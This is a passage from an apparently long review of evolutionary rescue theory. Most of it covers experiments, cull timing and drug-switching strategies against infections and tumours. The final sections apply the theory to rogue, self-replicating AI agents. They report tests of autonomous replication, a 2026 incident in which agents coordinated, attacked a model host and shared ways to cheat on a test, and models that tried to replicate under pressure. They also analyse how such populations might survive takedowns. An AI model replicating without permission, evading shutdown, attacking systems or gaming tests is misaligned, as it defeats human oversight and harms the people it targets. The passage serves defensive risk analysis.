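None of these experiments compares its results with Orr and Unckless's formulas for the time and depth of the trough. Melero-Jiménez and colleagues recorded when recovery began, at a median of eight transfers to fresh medium under salt and six under p-nitrophenol, but did not predict these times from mutation and growth rates measured beforehand. They measured population size by the cloudiness of the liquid, which is inaccurate when cells are very sparse. Ramsayer and colleagues counted colonies, which is more sensitive, but in their experiment on diversity they took only five counts after adding the antibiotic, so their data show a U but do not locate its lowest point precisely.

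A good test would need many populations and frequent counts. With the values in the bladder infection example, four in five rescued populations turn between about generations 250 and 450. Estimating the average turning point to within about 35 generations would take roughly 20 rescued populations. Only 18% survive, so the experiment would need more than 100 populations in total. The most distinctive prediction is that, for rescue by new mutation, the decline rate, r, changes the depth of the trough but not its average timing. To test this, researchers would have to vary r while keeping the mutant's advantage, s, the same.

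Uecker and colleagues know of no experiment that tests another basic prediction, that rescue is more likely when organisms can grow faster in the new environment. Researchers could test this by varying food quality, but they would have to control for any effect on the wild type's rate of decline and on the supply of mutations.

Many microbial experiments also differ from the models in how the population declines. Chevin and Bridle point out that the stress often only slows growth, as in the yeast experiment. The population shrinks because researchers repeatedly transfer a small sample to fresh medium, and the transferred cells multiply too slowly to make up for the dilution. Each transfer can also discard a rare mutant by chance. Models by Martin and colleagues and by Gifford and colleagues include these losses, but most others do not.

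Experiments have rarely tested what happens when individuals fail because too few others are around. In several studies of sexual reproduction in algae, researchers stopped sexual cycles when numbers became low, or left out populations that had died from causes other than the applied stress. According to Uecker and colleagues, none of these studies examined the difficulty of finding a mate as a disadvantage of sex. The studies therefore can't show whether a trough becomes dangerous at a critical size.

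*Phenotypic plasticity in evolutionary rescue experiments* (Chevin, Gallet and colleagues, 2012) recommends a new device, the morbidostat, for some of these tests. The morbidostat increases the antibiotic dose whenever a bacterial population grows past a set limit. This forces the population to decline again and lets researchers observe several rescues in succession.

### Why field evidence is harder to obtain

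Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have only one population, with no control population that can't evolve. Chevin and Bridle's 2025 review gives several reasons why this makes rescue hard to prove. Extinction involves chance, so estimating its probability requires many populations. Researchers must also follow them for enough generations to link genetic change to population growth, and conditions may improve in the meantime. If the decline is brief, researchers may notice only that the population survived.

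In Hawaii, an introduced fly finds male crickets by their song and lays its young on them. Within 20 generations, a mutation had spread that gave males silent, female-like wings and protected them from the fly. Bell counts this among several cases in which animals persisted after evolving resistance to a lethal enemy. The evolutionary change is clear, but showing that it rescued the crickets would also require evidence that the fly would otherwise have driven them extinct, since parasites do not always wipe out their hosts.

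A population can also be poorly adapted without declining. Chevin and Bridle describe Dutch great tits that produced fewer young because they laid their eggs at the wrong time. The population did not shrink, since the surviving young faced less competition and more of them went on to breed. A researcher who knew only that the birds were poorly adapted and had persisted might wrongly infer that evolution had saved them.

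Researchers can use models to estimate what would have happened without evolution. Uecker and colleagues discuss one such model for Tasmanian devils, which are evolving resistance to a contagious facial cancer, but say that uncertainty remains even in cases that seem clear. Researchers can also search DNA for signs of a past crash and of a useful gene that spread at about the same time. Together, these events often leave a pattern in the DNA that differs only slightly from that of a gene spreading through a stable population. Even when both events are clear, it is hard to show that the gene's spread ended the crash.

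Uecker and colleagues consider drug and pesticide resistance the strongest evidence of rescue outside the laboratory. People apply the same treatments in many places to eliminate populations, and they often monitor the results. The genetic change can be very fast. In field trials that Bell describes, the frequency of a gene for fungicide resistance in powdery mildew, a crop disease, rose from 2% to 58% after three treatments.

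Evidence of adaptation to climate change is common but rarely shows that evolution is fast enough to prevent extinction. Bell cites a 2014 review of 35 studies of land plants, all of which found some adaptive response. Of the 12 studies that compared the rate of adaptation with the rate of environmental change, 8 estimated that the plants were adapting too slowly to keep up.

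## When does added pressure do most to prevent rescue?

The best time to add pressure depends on the kind of pressure. Killing a fixed share of the population does most to prevent rescue at the start, before a rescue mutant has had time to multiply. Killing a fixed number of individuals does most near the trough, where that number is the largest share of the total, and so does a lasting new treatment that works against the rescue mutants.

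### One cull at different times

This example is a calculation for the bladder infection, not an experiment. With N0 = 10,000, r = 0.01, s = 0.02, u = 1 in 100,000 and no resistant cells at the start, the infection has an 18% chance of rescue under the original drug alone. The added pressure kills 90% of the cells at a single moment, mutants and wild types alike, while the original drug continues.

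At the onset, this cull leaves 1,000 cells. They produce a tenth as many mutants during their decline as 10,000 cells would, so the chance of rescue falls to 2%.

A later cull has to overcome lineages that are already growing. A successful lineage of age a has about 50e^((s − r)a) members on average. The cull leaves a tenth of them, each with a 2% chance of founding a lasting lineage, so the expected number that succeed is

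y = 0.1 × e^((s − r)a).

Lineages of the same age vary widely in size. After accounting for this variation, the chance that a lineage survives the cull is about y/(1 + y). A lineage 100 generations old at the cull has a 21% chance of surviving, and one 300 generations old has a 67% chance. A lineage that began at generation 69, the median for successful mutations, has about an even chance of surviving a cull at generation 300. Averaged over all lineage ages, the chance of rescue after a cull at generation 300 is 9%.

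The table repeats the calculation for other times. The last column is for a cull that kills 90% of the wild type but spares the mutants, as a higher dose of the same drug might.

| Generation of the cull | Average size of a rescued population just before it | Chance of rescue if the cull kills both types | Chance of rescue if mutants escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 2% | 2% |
| 100 | 3,747 | 3% | 13% |
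| 200 | 1,538 | 5% | 16% |
| 300 (trough) | 1,000 | 9% | 17% |
| 500 | 3,777 | 15% | 18% |

A cull of both types gradually becomes less effective the later it comes. At generation 100 it is nearly as effective as at the onset, because most lineages are still small. At the trough it halves the chance of rescue, the same reduction as removing just over half of the population at the onset. After full recovery it has almost no effect. If the cull comes when the population has regained 10,000 members, about 1,000 mutants survive, and the chance that all their lineages fail is e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million.

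A cull that mutants escape loses most of its effect much sooner, because it can only prevent mutations that have not yet happened. More than 60% of the successful mutations have already arisen by generation 100.

### Killing a share or killing a number

The results change if the effort removes 900 individuals instead of 90%. At the onset, 900 is 9% of the population, and removing them lowers the chance of rescue from 18% to 17%. At the trough, 900 is 90% of the average rescued population, so the chance falls to about 9%. Lowering it that far at the onset would take more than 5,000 removals. If every population lost exactly 900 at the trough, the chance would fall to between 6% and 7%, because populations with fewer than 900 members would be wiped out.

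Whether added pressure removes a fixed share of the population or a fixed number depends on how it kills. A drug that kills nine cells in ten removes the same share whether there are a million cells or a thousand. Traps also tend to remove a share, since they catch fewer animals when fewer pass by. A team that searches for individuals and destroys them can remove a fixed number each day, as long as the last few are no harder to find than the first. If they are harder to find, the advantage of waiting for the trough shrinks.

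The distinction between removing a fraction of the population and removing a fixed number also matters when adaptation involves many genes. In the example from Peniston and colleagues with the milder environmental shift, 10,000 individuals fall to about 280 and then recover. Without crowding, a 90% cull at any time before the trough reduces every later population size to a tenth of what it would have been, so the low point becomes about 28. An early cull also keeps the population small for longer, which further helps prevent rescue. Removing 250 individuals at the onset would lower the trough by only about 7, whereas removing 250 at the trough would leave about 30.

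### Pressure that lasts

Extra pressure is often continuous rather than a single event. Suppose that, from the onset, it raises the infection's decline rate, r, from 0.01 to 0.015. If the pressure also slows the mutants, they grow by only 0.5% per generation, and the chance of rescue falls from 18% to 6%. If it doesn't affect the mutants, they still grow by 1% per generation, and the chance falls only to 12%.

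Lasting pressure also does most to prevent rescue when it starts early. If it starts at generation 300, it lowers the chance of rescue only from 18% to about 16% when it slows both types, and hardly changes it when the mutants escape. Stronger pressure can make up for a late start only if the mutants can't escape it and r rises above s, so that they decline too.

The mutants can often survive a higher dose of the original drug, because they spread by resisting it. A treatment that works in a different way is more likely to kill them.

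### A different treatment near the trough

When a new drug replaces the old one, the population needs a second rescue to survive, and its size at the switch replaces N0 in the calculation. Suppose that the new drug affects the bladder infection exactly as the first did, and that resistance to the first drug gives no protection against the second. The chance of rescue by a mutation that arises after the switch is then 2% if the doctor switches at a trough of 1,000 cells, and 18% if the doctor waits until the infection has regrown to 10,000.

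This simple count leaves out cells that already resist the second drug when treatment with it starts. Patil, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer using two-strike therapy*, included them in a tumour model with four kinds of cell: sensitive to both drugs, resistant to only the first, resistant to only the second, and resistant to both. They calculated the chance of eradication for each switching time and checked the results with simulations of individual births, deaths and mutations. The best time to switch was close to the trough, sometimes slightly before it and sometimes slightly after.

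They also found that switching somewhat late was usually better than switching too early. Cells that resist only the second drug keep dying while the first treatment continues. Waiting too long is also risky, because the growing cells that resist the first drug can acquire resistance to the second. In most cases of interest, the cells that resist only the second drug die off faster than the growing cells acquire this second resistance.

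A rough calculation from the paper's main example shows the size of the difference. The tumour starts with a million sensitive cells and 100 of each type that resists one drug. If we ignore competition, it shrinks to 20,000 cells around day 4, when an average of 0.3 of the original 100 cells resistant to the second drug remain. By the trough of about 2,000 cells, around day 7, that average is about 0.002. The tumour regrows to 20,000 cells around day 13, by which time it has produced an average of about 0.1 new lineages that resist both drugs. Switching drugs at 20,000 cells is therefore safer during regrowth than during the decline. Patil and colleagues found that this advantage largely disappeared if no cells resisted the second drug at the start.

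Even a well-timed switch is less likely to cure a larger tumour. With the paper's main parameter values and no competition, a 95% chance of cure requires a tumour of at most about 7 million cells when treatment begins, even if the switch comes at the trough. This limit is thousands of times higher than with one drug alone, but the lung cancer that Foo and Leder modelled had a billion cells. When Patil and colleagues included competition, the chance of cure never exceeded 40% for tumours that began with more than 100 million cells. They expect adding more drugs to the sequence to help with larger tumours.

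Earlier simulations by Gatenby and colleagues in 2020 suggested switching while the tumour was still shrinking, sometimes long before the trough. Patil and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the second treatment, which in the 2020 model was a one-off treatment that removed a fixed share of the tumour while the first drug continued. As in the worked case above, removing a fixed share favours acting early. The 2020 model also assumed that cancer cells grow poorly when few others are nearby, so a modest reduction could push the tumour below a critical size from which it could not recover. Without that assumption, such a reduction would rarely make much difference.

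### What a switch at the trough has to eliminate

In *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction*, Dabi, Brown and colleagues (2026), Gatenby among them, agree with Patil and colleagues about timing. They simulated 50 patients, each with a tumour that grew from one cell to about a million before treatment. For every possible switching time, they replayed each tumour's history up to the switch and then simulated 100 different futures. With one mutation rate, switching at the trough came within 3% of the best possible result for about 70% of patients.

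The other patients usually still had some cells that resisted the second drug. In these patients, switching drugs exactly at the trough almost always failed, and continuing the first drug for at least one more cycle often worked much better. The tumour was growing again by then, but the cells taking over were vulnerable to the second drug.

In a larger set of simulations, Dabi and colleagues found that whether any cells resisted the second drug at the switch predicted extinction almost perfectly (rank correlation −0.996), better than population size did (−0.852). At the best switching time, 99% of tumours without such cells died out. When these cells made up as much as one in 1,000, only 6% of tumours died out, and above that share none did. Dabi and colleagues acknowledge that the exact frequency could matter more in real tumours, which are much larger than the simulated ones and so can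 contain resistant cells at extremely low frequencies.

For the same reason, treatment works better when the stronger drug is used first. At one mutation rate, about 81% of tumours died out when each drug killed 75% of sensitive cells per cycle. When the first drug killed only 65%, about 61% of tumours died out, while weakening the second drug instead had hardly any effect. A stronger first drug reduces the tumour to a smaller minimum size, so the cells that resist the second drug are more likely to die out.

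Doctors usually can't see the trough when it happens, because the tumour is often too small to detect and only later growth confirms that the lowest point has passed. Dabi and colleagues found that waiting until the tumour had grown 10% above its minimum still gave a better than 90% chance of extinction on average. Waiting for 150% growth lowered this to about 80%. Both figures depend on measuring a tumour that may have only a few thousand cells. Standard practice is to wait for a visible relapse, which comes far later. Patil and colleagues suggest tracking a substitute for tumour size where one exists, such as a protein that prostate tumours release into the blood. They list three small trials of this approach, in prostate, breast and soft-tissue cancer, but report no results from them.

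A laboratory experiment gives some direct support for adding pressure near the trough. Torres-Barceló, Arias-Sánchez and colleagues (2014), in *A Window of Opportunity to Control the Bacterial Pathogen Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, infected bacteria with a phage, a virus that kills them, and added the antibiotic streptomycin at the same time, 12 hours later or 24 hours later. Each treatment alone cut bacterial numbers by up to a factor of a million, but every population given only one treatment rebounded within 70 hours. With both treatments, 30 of 54 populations stayed at low density. Bacterial numbers and antibiotic resistance were lowest with the 12-hour delay, when the phage was having its greatest effect. Using 2.4 times as much antibiotic did not significantly change final numbers.

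The experiment is a limited test of the theory because it compared only three starting times. The early antibiotic may also have failed for a reason unrelated to population size. Torres-Barceló and colleagues suggest that it damaged the bacteria so much that the phage could not multiply well inside them. Their explanation for the 24-hour result is closer to the theory, since they think the bacteria had already begun to recover.

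### Using both treatments at once

A doctor can give both drugs from the start instead of timing a switch. A cell can then grow only if it resists both. If each resistance mutation occurs in 1 in 100,000 cell divisions, and the two occur independently, both will occur in the same division once in 10 billion. Cells with only one mutation may still decline in number, which would leave them little time to acquire the other.

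Dabi and colleagues found that simultaneous treatment usually did better than even the best-timed switch between drugs. It did so whenever no single mutation could protect against both drugs and each drug in the combination killed at least 45% of sensitive cells per cycle. The drugs used in sequence each killed 90%.

Cross-resistance, in which one mutation protects against both drugs, can reverse the result. Dabi and colleagues compared two drugs given together, each killing 40% of sensitive cells per cycle, with the same drugs given in turn, each killing 80%. Sequential treatment did better only when the shared mutation gave more than 40% of the protection of a mutation specific to one drug. When it gave 50%, the tumour died out in 63% of simulations with the best-timed sequence and in 10% with simultaneous treatment.

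Giving the drugs in sequence worked better than giving them together because treatment with the first drug eventually removed many of the cross-resistant cells. These cells spread at first because they survived better than sensitive cells, but they were later outcompeted by cells that were fully resistant to the first drug and unprotected against the second. Under simultaneous treatment, the cross-resistant cells kept spreading. As cross-resistance approached full protection, both strategies usually failed.

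Toxicity can also favour giving two drugs in sequence, as Patil and colleagues show. Suppose that cells resistant to the first drug would grow by 3% a day without treatment, and that a full dose of the second kills 4% a day, so the cells decline by 1% a day. If the patient can tolerate only half a dose of each drug when they are given together, the second kills just 2% a day and the cells grow by 1%. If the same is true of cells resistant to the second drug, no way of dividing one full dose between the two drugs can control both types of cell, but giving each drug at full strength in turn might.

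Given these results, simultaneous treatment is the better choice when patients can tolerate effective doses of both drugs and cross-resistance is weak. Switching drugs near the trough makes more sense when either condition fails.

### When harsher treatment helps resistant types

The calculations for the bladder infection leave out competition. In a real infection, wild-type cells may use up food that the mutants need and provoke an immune response that attacks both. Killing the wild-type cells faster can therefore help the mutants grow, an effect called competitive release.

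Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, combined this effect with the supply of mutations. Their probability of resistance has the same form as the rescue formula, 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard from new and existing resistant cells at a given dose. A higher dose reduces the supply of new mutants, but it also removes the competitors of resistant cells, which raises each resistant cell's chance of escaping.

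The hazard from new mutants is close to zero without the drug, because the wild type suppresses them. The total hazard is also close to zero at an extremely high dose, which stops even resistant cells from growing, so it is highest somewhere in between. If the curve has a single peak, as it did in all of Day and Read's models, the safest dose is either the lowest that treats the patient effectively or the highest that the patient can tolerate.

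A small change in the resistant strain's drug sensitivity can determine whether the highest tolerable dose or the lowest effective dose is better. Day and Read simulated an infection that the immune system could clear, with 5,000 runs at each dose. When the highest tolerable dose also suppressed the resistant strain, it was the best choice. They then raised only the dose needed to halve that strain's growth rate, from 0.45 to 0.6 in the model's units. The highest tolerable dose no longer controlled the strain, and the lowest effective dose became the better choice. High doses then led to fewer but much larger outbreaks of resistance.

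These results appear to contradict a study by Ankomah and Levin that favoured high doses. Day and Read point out that the earlier study counted resistance as soon as one resistant microbe appeared, which is less likely at high doses. They counted resistance only when the strain became common enough to cause symptoms or spread, which also depends on how well it grows once its competitors have gone. Day and Read's measure is closer to rescue, because most single mutants die out.

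Experiments support the peak at intermediate doses, which Day and Read describe as arguably the most robust finding in research on dose and resistance. They cite some examples in which lower doses produced less resistance and others in which higher doses did, so the evidence does not favour either low or high doses in general. Modern HIV treatment clearly supports aggressive treatment, because the recommended combination of drugs can completely stop the virus from replicating in patients who take it.

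The argument for lighter treatment depends on something else eliminating the population, as the patient's immune system does in Day and Read's simulations. Without such help, pressure too weak to make the wild type decline leaves the population in place indefinitely. If the aim is elimination, competitive release is a better reason to add a treatment that also kills the mutants than to ease the pressure on the wild type.

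### Protected pockets

Rescue is also harder to prevent if the pressure misses some individuals. Balstad and Baskett (2026), in *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, studied this from the opposite point of view, that of conservationists who want animals to survive a new disease. They simulated populations in which the disease spread gradually, so some animals were healthy at any given time, and compared them with populations in which every animal without the protective gene became infected at once and stayed infected. They ran each combination of settings 2,500 times.

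Evolutionary rescue was more likely when some animals escaped the disease than when none did, even though the protective gene had the same advantages and disadvantages either way. The healthy animals continued to reproduce, which slowed the decline and gave the gene more time to spread. Selection for the gene can be weaker in this situation, because fewer animals without it die, but Balstad and Baskett found that the benefit to population growth mattered more in the cases they examined. This is a reason to reach every individual when trying to eliminate a population.

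Suppose that, in the bladder infection, a pocket the drug can't reach holds a constant 1,000 additional wild-type cells. Over 1,000 generations, the pocket produces a million cells, as many as the exposed population produces during its whole decline. If mutants from the pocket can spread into the treated area and do as well there as other mutants, the chance that a resistant lineage establishes rises from 18% to 33%, and it keeps rising for as long as the pocket lasts. Strictly, this isn't evolutionary rescue, because the sheltered cells would survive without evolving.

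Adding pressure outside the pocket is less effective at preventing rescue than reaching the pocket itself. If resistant cells escape the extra pressure, raising r from 0.01 to 0.015 in the exposed population lowers the probability of rescue only from 33% to 28%. Destroying the pocket at the start lowers it to 18%.

Pressure that spreads by contact can create a similar gap, because it weakens as the population shrinks. In Balstad and Baskett's simulations, a disease with no outside source often disappeared before its hosts did. As numbers fell, infected animals met fewer healthy ones, the disease died out by chance, and the population recovered without adapting. Phages have the same limit, since they can multiply only inside bacteria. Such a pressure may be very effective when the population is large but need to be combined with another treatment near the trough.

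## How far does the theory apply to rogue AI populations?

A rogue AI population is a group of AI agents that keep themselves running and copy themselves without human permission. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on a computer. To copy itself fully, it has to install three things on another machine, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists as the model's weights, the application code and the software environment in which they run. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a large model can have more than 100 gigabytes of them.)

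Rescue theory applies to a rogue AI population only while it is shrinking. If defenders shut down running copies faster than the population replaces them, it shrinks like the bacteria in the bladder infection and survives only if a variant that can withstand the shutdowns spreads. If copying is faster, the population grows without adapting and needs no rescue. Researchers have not documented a rogue AI population outside a test, so nobody knows which case would apply.

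### What tests have shown

METR, a research organisation that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models, introduced a "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as covering autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the abilities this would take. Its RepliBench tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing copies and keeping them running. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI judged that models were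 unlikely to succeed in real conditions. RepliBench tests each step separately, and AISI does not claim that passing every task means a model could complete the whole process. AISI's blog listed no newer replication result up to 26 October 2026, so these scores describe models more than a year old.

Air and colleagues tested the whole process on newer models. They told agents to break into a vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 2 of 36 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 29 of 36, excluding runs in which the model refused. The Claude agents installed a different model because they had no access to their own weights. Agents built on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs. In a separate trial, it spread through a chain of machines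 on three continents, making three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes with no human help after the first instruction.

Those servers were much easier targets than most real ones. The agents knew where to find them, and each had a single deliberate weakness, no layers of defence and the costly processors that a large model needs. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines on the internet would probably be the main obstacle for a rogue agent, but they did not test that step. They also told the agents to replicate, so they measured only ability, and they cite mixed evidence on inclination. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to replicate when the task put them under operational pressure, but AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests.

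Two broader assessments are cautious. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed had conflicting results. Their October 2026 review covers only models available by mid-2025, so it omits the stronger models that Air and colleagues tested.

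A large group of agents did act together without permission in July 2026, but it depended on newcomers to grow, like a population that immigration maintains. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had launched for a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their numbers rose when OpenAI launched further batches, and their activity wound down after many of the runs ended.

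### What the symbols would stand for

The table translates the symbols of the rescue formula. It counts time in days, because an AI agent has no natural generation.

| Symbol | Meaning for a rogue AI population | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| N0 | Copies running when takedowns begin | Nothing, since no such population is known |
| r | Net share of running copies lost per day, after counting new copies | Only copying times and success rates in laboratories |
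| u | Chance per running copy per day of producing a variant that can withstand the takedowns | Nothing |
| s | The variant's advantage over the original in daily growth | Nothing |
| p0 | Share of copies that can already withstand the takedowns when they begin | Nothing |

Laboratory copying times are a poor guide to r. Air and colleagues' agents took 30 to 60 minutes to replicate. If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become more than a billion in 30 hours, but too few machines can run the model for that to happen. The success rates are more informative. To hold the population steady, each copy must make one successful copy, on average, before a takedown stops it. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33%, that takes about three attempts. A larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, succeeded in 19%, 9% and 6% of runs against three successive targets, and at 6% it would need about 17 attempts.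 Nobody knows how many attempts a rogue agent would get on real, defended machines.

The mutation rate, u, is even harder to estimate, because computers can copy files without error. Bacteria get new variants from copying mistakes, but variants of an AI agent would come mainly from changes to its instructions, memory, tools or weights, which can happen while the agent is running. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) describes a recent system in which an agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory during a continuous run. The paper calls for regulators to assess whether a system can replicate, whether changes persist, how changes arise, what selection favours and what the system can access. Regulators do not yet have measurable thresholds for any of these.

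Even exact values for every symbol in the table would leave the probability of rescue uncertain, because establishment also depends on how quickly copies are made and removed. Suppose that a rogue population has the bladder infection's values, counted per day, and starts with no resistant copies, so it produces ten variants on average. If a variant copies itself once a day and takedowns remove copies almost as fast, it has a 1% chance of establishing, and the population has about a 10% chance of rescue. If it copies itself only once every 20 days and takedowns are correspondingly rare, those chances rise to 20% and 86%. The values are invented, but they show that the chance of rescue can depend heavily on the speed of copying and removal, which no one has measured.

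### Domesticated or feral?

Biologists and philosophers disagree about how close AI is to evolving outside human control. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (PNAS, April 2026), distinguishes two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, people decide which systems are good and control their reproduction. In the "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts the distinction in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* but argues that AI is still thoroughly domesticated. He published a shorter version of his argument in PNAS in July.

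Müller and colleagues' best argument is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system escape control. Farmers, by contrast, bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which did not affect the farmers' ability to control them. Great intelligence is not necessary for harm, however. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates its hosts without any intelligence. The summary's most relevant claim for rescue is that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that allow escape, much as antibiotics select for resistance.

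Humans may also select AI systems less uniformly than a single breeder would. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues point out that anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model. A company may select for obedience, while later users select for attention-grabbing content or skill in cyberattacks. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cite Air and colleagues' replication results as a sign that a move to the ecosystem scenario is becoming possible.

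Boudry's best argument is that people still decide which AI systems get copied. This is largely true even of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, which Müller and colleagues describe as a step towards an ecosystem. Its designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring. On open-weight models, Boudry replies that selection by many people is still selective breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the many breeds of dog, and a similar variety of tastes makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. Greater ability need not bring a drive to escape either, since chess programs play far better than the best humans and are no harder to control.

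*What Does AI Want?*, a later essay by Boudry, applies the same reasoning to deception. A deceptive trait spreads among animals because it helps them leave offspring, but the number of copies of a deployed model does not depend on whether anyone believes its deceptive answers. Breeders relied on testing by behaviour alone for millennia before anyone understood genetics.

Boudry has the stronger case about the present. In the replication tests, people chose the goal, prepared the machines and ended the experiments, and nobody has shown that agents evolved to survive. But the two sides largely agree about what would happen if AI escaped human control. Boudry thinks some systems will plausibly go feral one day, through accident or malice, and that attempts to eradicate them would select for resistance. He and Simon Friederich had already conceded in *The Selfish Machine* that superintelligent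 AIs competing and reproducing in this way could gravely endanger human societies. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

Boudry expects selfish drives to take thousands or even millions of generations of blind selection to evolve. Evolutionary rescue requires much less change, because one heritable difference that keeps some copies running can be enough. This is true regardless of who released the population or whether its members have their own goals.

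Müller and colleagues' comparison with antibiotics is also incomplete, because takedowns can favour resistant variants only if some exist. In the bladder infection, the drug favours resistance throughout, yet 82% of populations die out because no resistant lineage becomes established. A population of nearly identical AI agents might never produce a resistant variant.

Researchers also disagree about the likely outcome of a long contest. Boudry compares feral AIs to computer viruses, which defenders have fought for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. Viruses are probably the closest precedent, but people write and update most of them, so their history is weak evidence about programs that adapt on their own. Müller and colleagues think the possible collapse of society justifies strict regulation now. Boudry answers that applying the precautionary principle can do more harm than good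 if people ignore the benefits they lose by restricting a technology, as he thinks they did with nuclear power.

### Where the assumptions fail

Several assumptions behind the rescue formula do not hold for software. Some of the resulting errors make rescue look too likely and others too unlikely. Without measurements, no one can say which would dominate.

**Identical copies share their weaknesses.** Orr and Unckless treat each mutant's fate as independent of the others', but a takedown that works on one copy of an AI agent is likely to work on every identical copy, which lowers the chance of rescue. In the bladder infection, an average of 0.2 mutants establish, which gives an 18% chance of rescue. Suppose instead that defenders have a 90% chance of finding a method that stops every variant, and that an average of two variants establish if the defenders don't find one. The overall average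 is still 0.2, but the chance of rescue is only about 9%. Wahl and Campos found the same kind of loss in populations with only a limited set of possible mutations.

Large numbers also protect a population less when its members share weaknesses. The 500 mutants at the average trough have only a 1 in 22,000 chance of all dying out through separate accidents. But if defenders have a 5% chance of finding a flaw shared by 500 AI copies, the risk of losing all the copies is at least 5%, and it would be no lower for 50,000 identical copies. A rogue AI population could therefore remain vulnerable long after its numbers had recovered.

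**Useful changes can spread between unrelated lineages.** In the rescue formula, a mutation passes only from parent to offspring. Bacteria can also pick up resistance genes from unrelated lineages, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* suggests that AI could do something similar with code. The agents in the July 2026 incident shared what they had learned. METR found that more than 50 agents joined their main message board within a few hours of the first message, and that agents sent over 70,000 messages and files in total. Most of the information they came to share was about ways to cheat on the test.

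Sideways spread makes rescue more likely and the trough shallower. Suppose that, in the bladder infection, each mutant also converts one wild-type cell every 100 generations. While mutants are rare, they then grow by 2% a generation instead of 1%. This doubles each mutant's chance of establishing and raises the chance of rescue from 18% to 33%. By the same approximations as before, the trough comes on average at about generation 235 instead of 300, with about 1,500 cells instead of 1,000. Sharing can also spread mistakes. Many of the agents in the July incident wrongly believed that the test would check how they had reached their answers, and passed this belief on to newcomers.

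**Room to grow may be scarce.** The basic formula ignores competition for space. A rogue AI population would need machines with suitable processors, and Air and colleagues note that few servers on the open internet have them. If the original copies already occupied most of the available machines, a variant would have little room to spread until takedowns freed some. That would make rescue less likely, as crowding does in the biological models. A population whose agents came to rely on one another's work could also fail if it fell below a critical size, like the cooperating bacteria that Goldberg and Friedman modelled.

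**Variants may be designed.** Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could predict what it needs to survive and add suitable code, without waiting for a helpful mutation to arise by chance. A person could make such changes too. The rate u might then rise in response to takedowns instead of staying constant, in which case the formula would understate the chance of rescue.

**An AI population can survive with no running copies.** A model's weights can remain in storage after its last running copy stops, much as a plant species can survive as buried seed. Open-weight models' files are already public, and some of Air and colleagues' agents downloaded weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine they were running on.

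A stored file does nothing until a person or another program starts it. If it contains only the original type, the restarted copies will decline again under the same takedowns. A variant's changes last only if they have been stored too. But each restart gives the population another chance to produce a successful variant. If each attempt began with the bladder infection's values and had an independent 18% chance of rescue, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 63%. The number of running copies could therefore fall to zero several times before the population recovered.

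## When would pressure on a rogue AI population matter most?

Pressure would probably be most effective before any AI agents escape. After an escape, the theory supports using broad measures at the start, removing individual copies near the trough, and switching to a different kind of measure after a rebound. Nobody has tested this timing on AI. The support for it comes from the rescue formulas, comparisons with germs and tumours, and police operations against botnets, which are remotely controlled networks of hijacked computers.

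These phases exist only if defenders can make the population shrink. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, estimate that small models spreading between household devices might take days to double. If they doubled every three days, defenders would have to remove more than 21% of the running copies each day to shrink the population. If they doubled every week, a little over 9% a day would be enough.

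### Before any copy escapes

Prevention can reduce both the number of copies that escape, N0, and the share that can already withstand takedowns, p0. As a theoretical example with invented values, suppose 10,000 copies escape, five of them already resistant, and the other values are those of the bladder infection, counted per day. The chance of rescue is 26%, but it falls to 2% if only 1,000 copies escape and none is resistant.

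Müller and colleagues want humans to keep central control over the reproduction of AI systems. In summarizing their recommendations, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this control must be complete because partial control selects for systems that can escape it. But under the rescue formula, even partial control can lower the chance of rescue. If it stopped nine in ten ordinary copies and none of the five resistant ones, resistant copies would make up ten times as large a share of those that escaped. The chance of rescue would still fall from 26% to 11%, because far fewer ordinary copies would be left to produce new variants.

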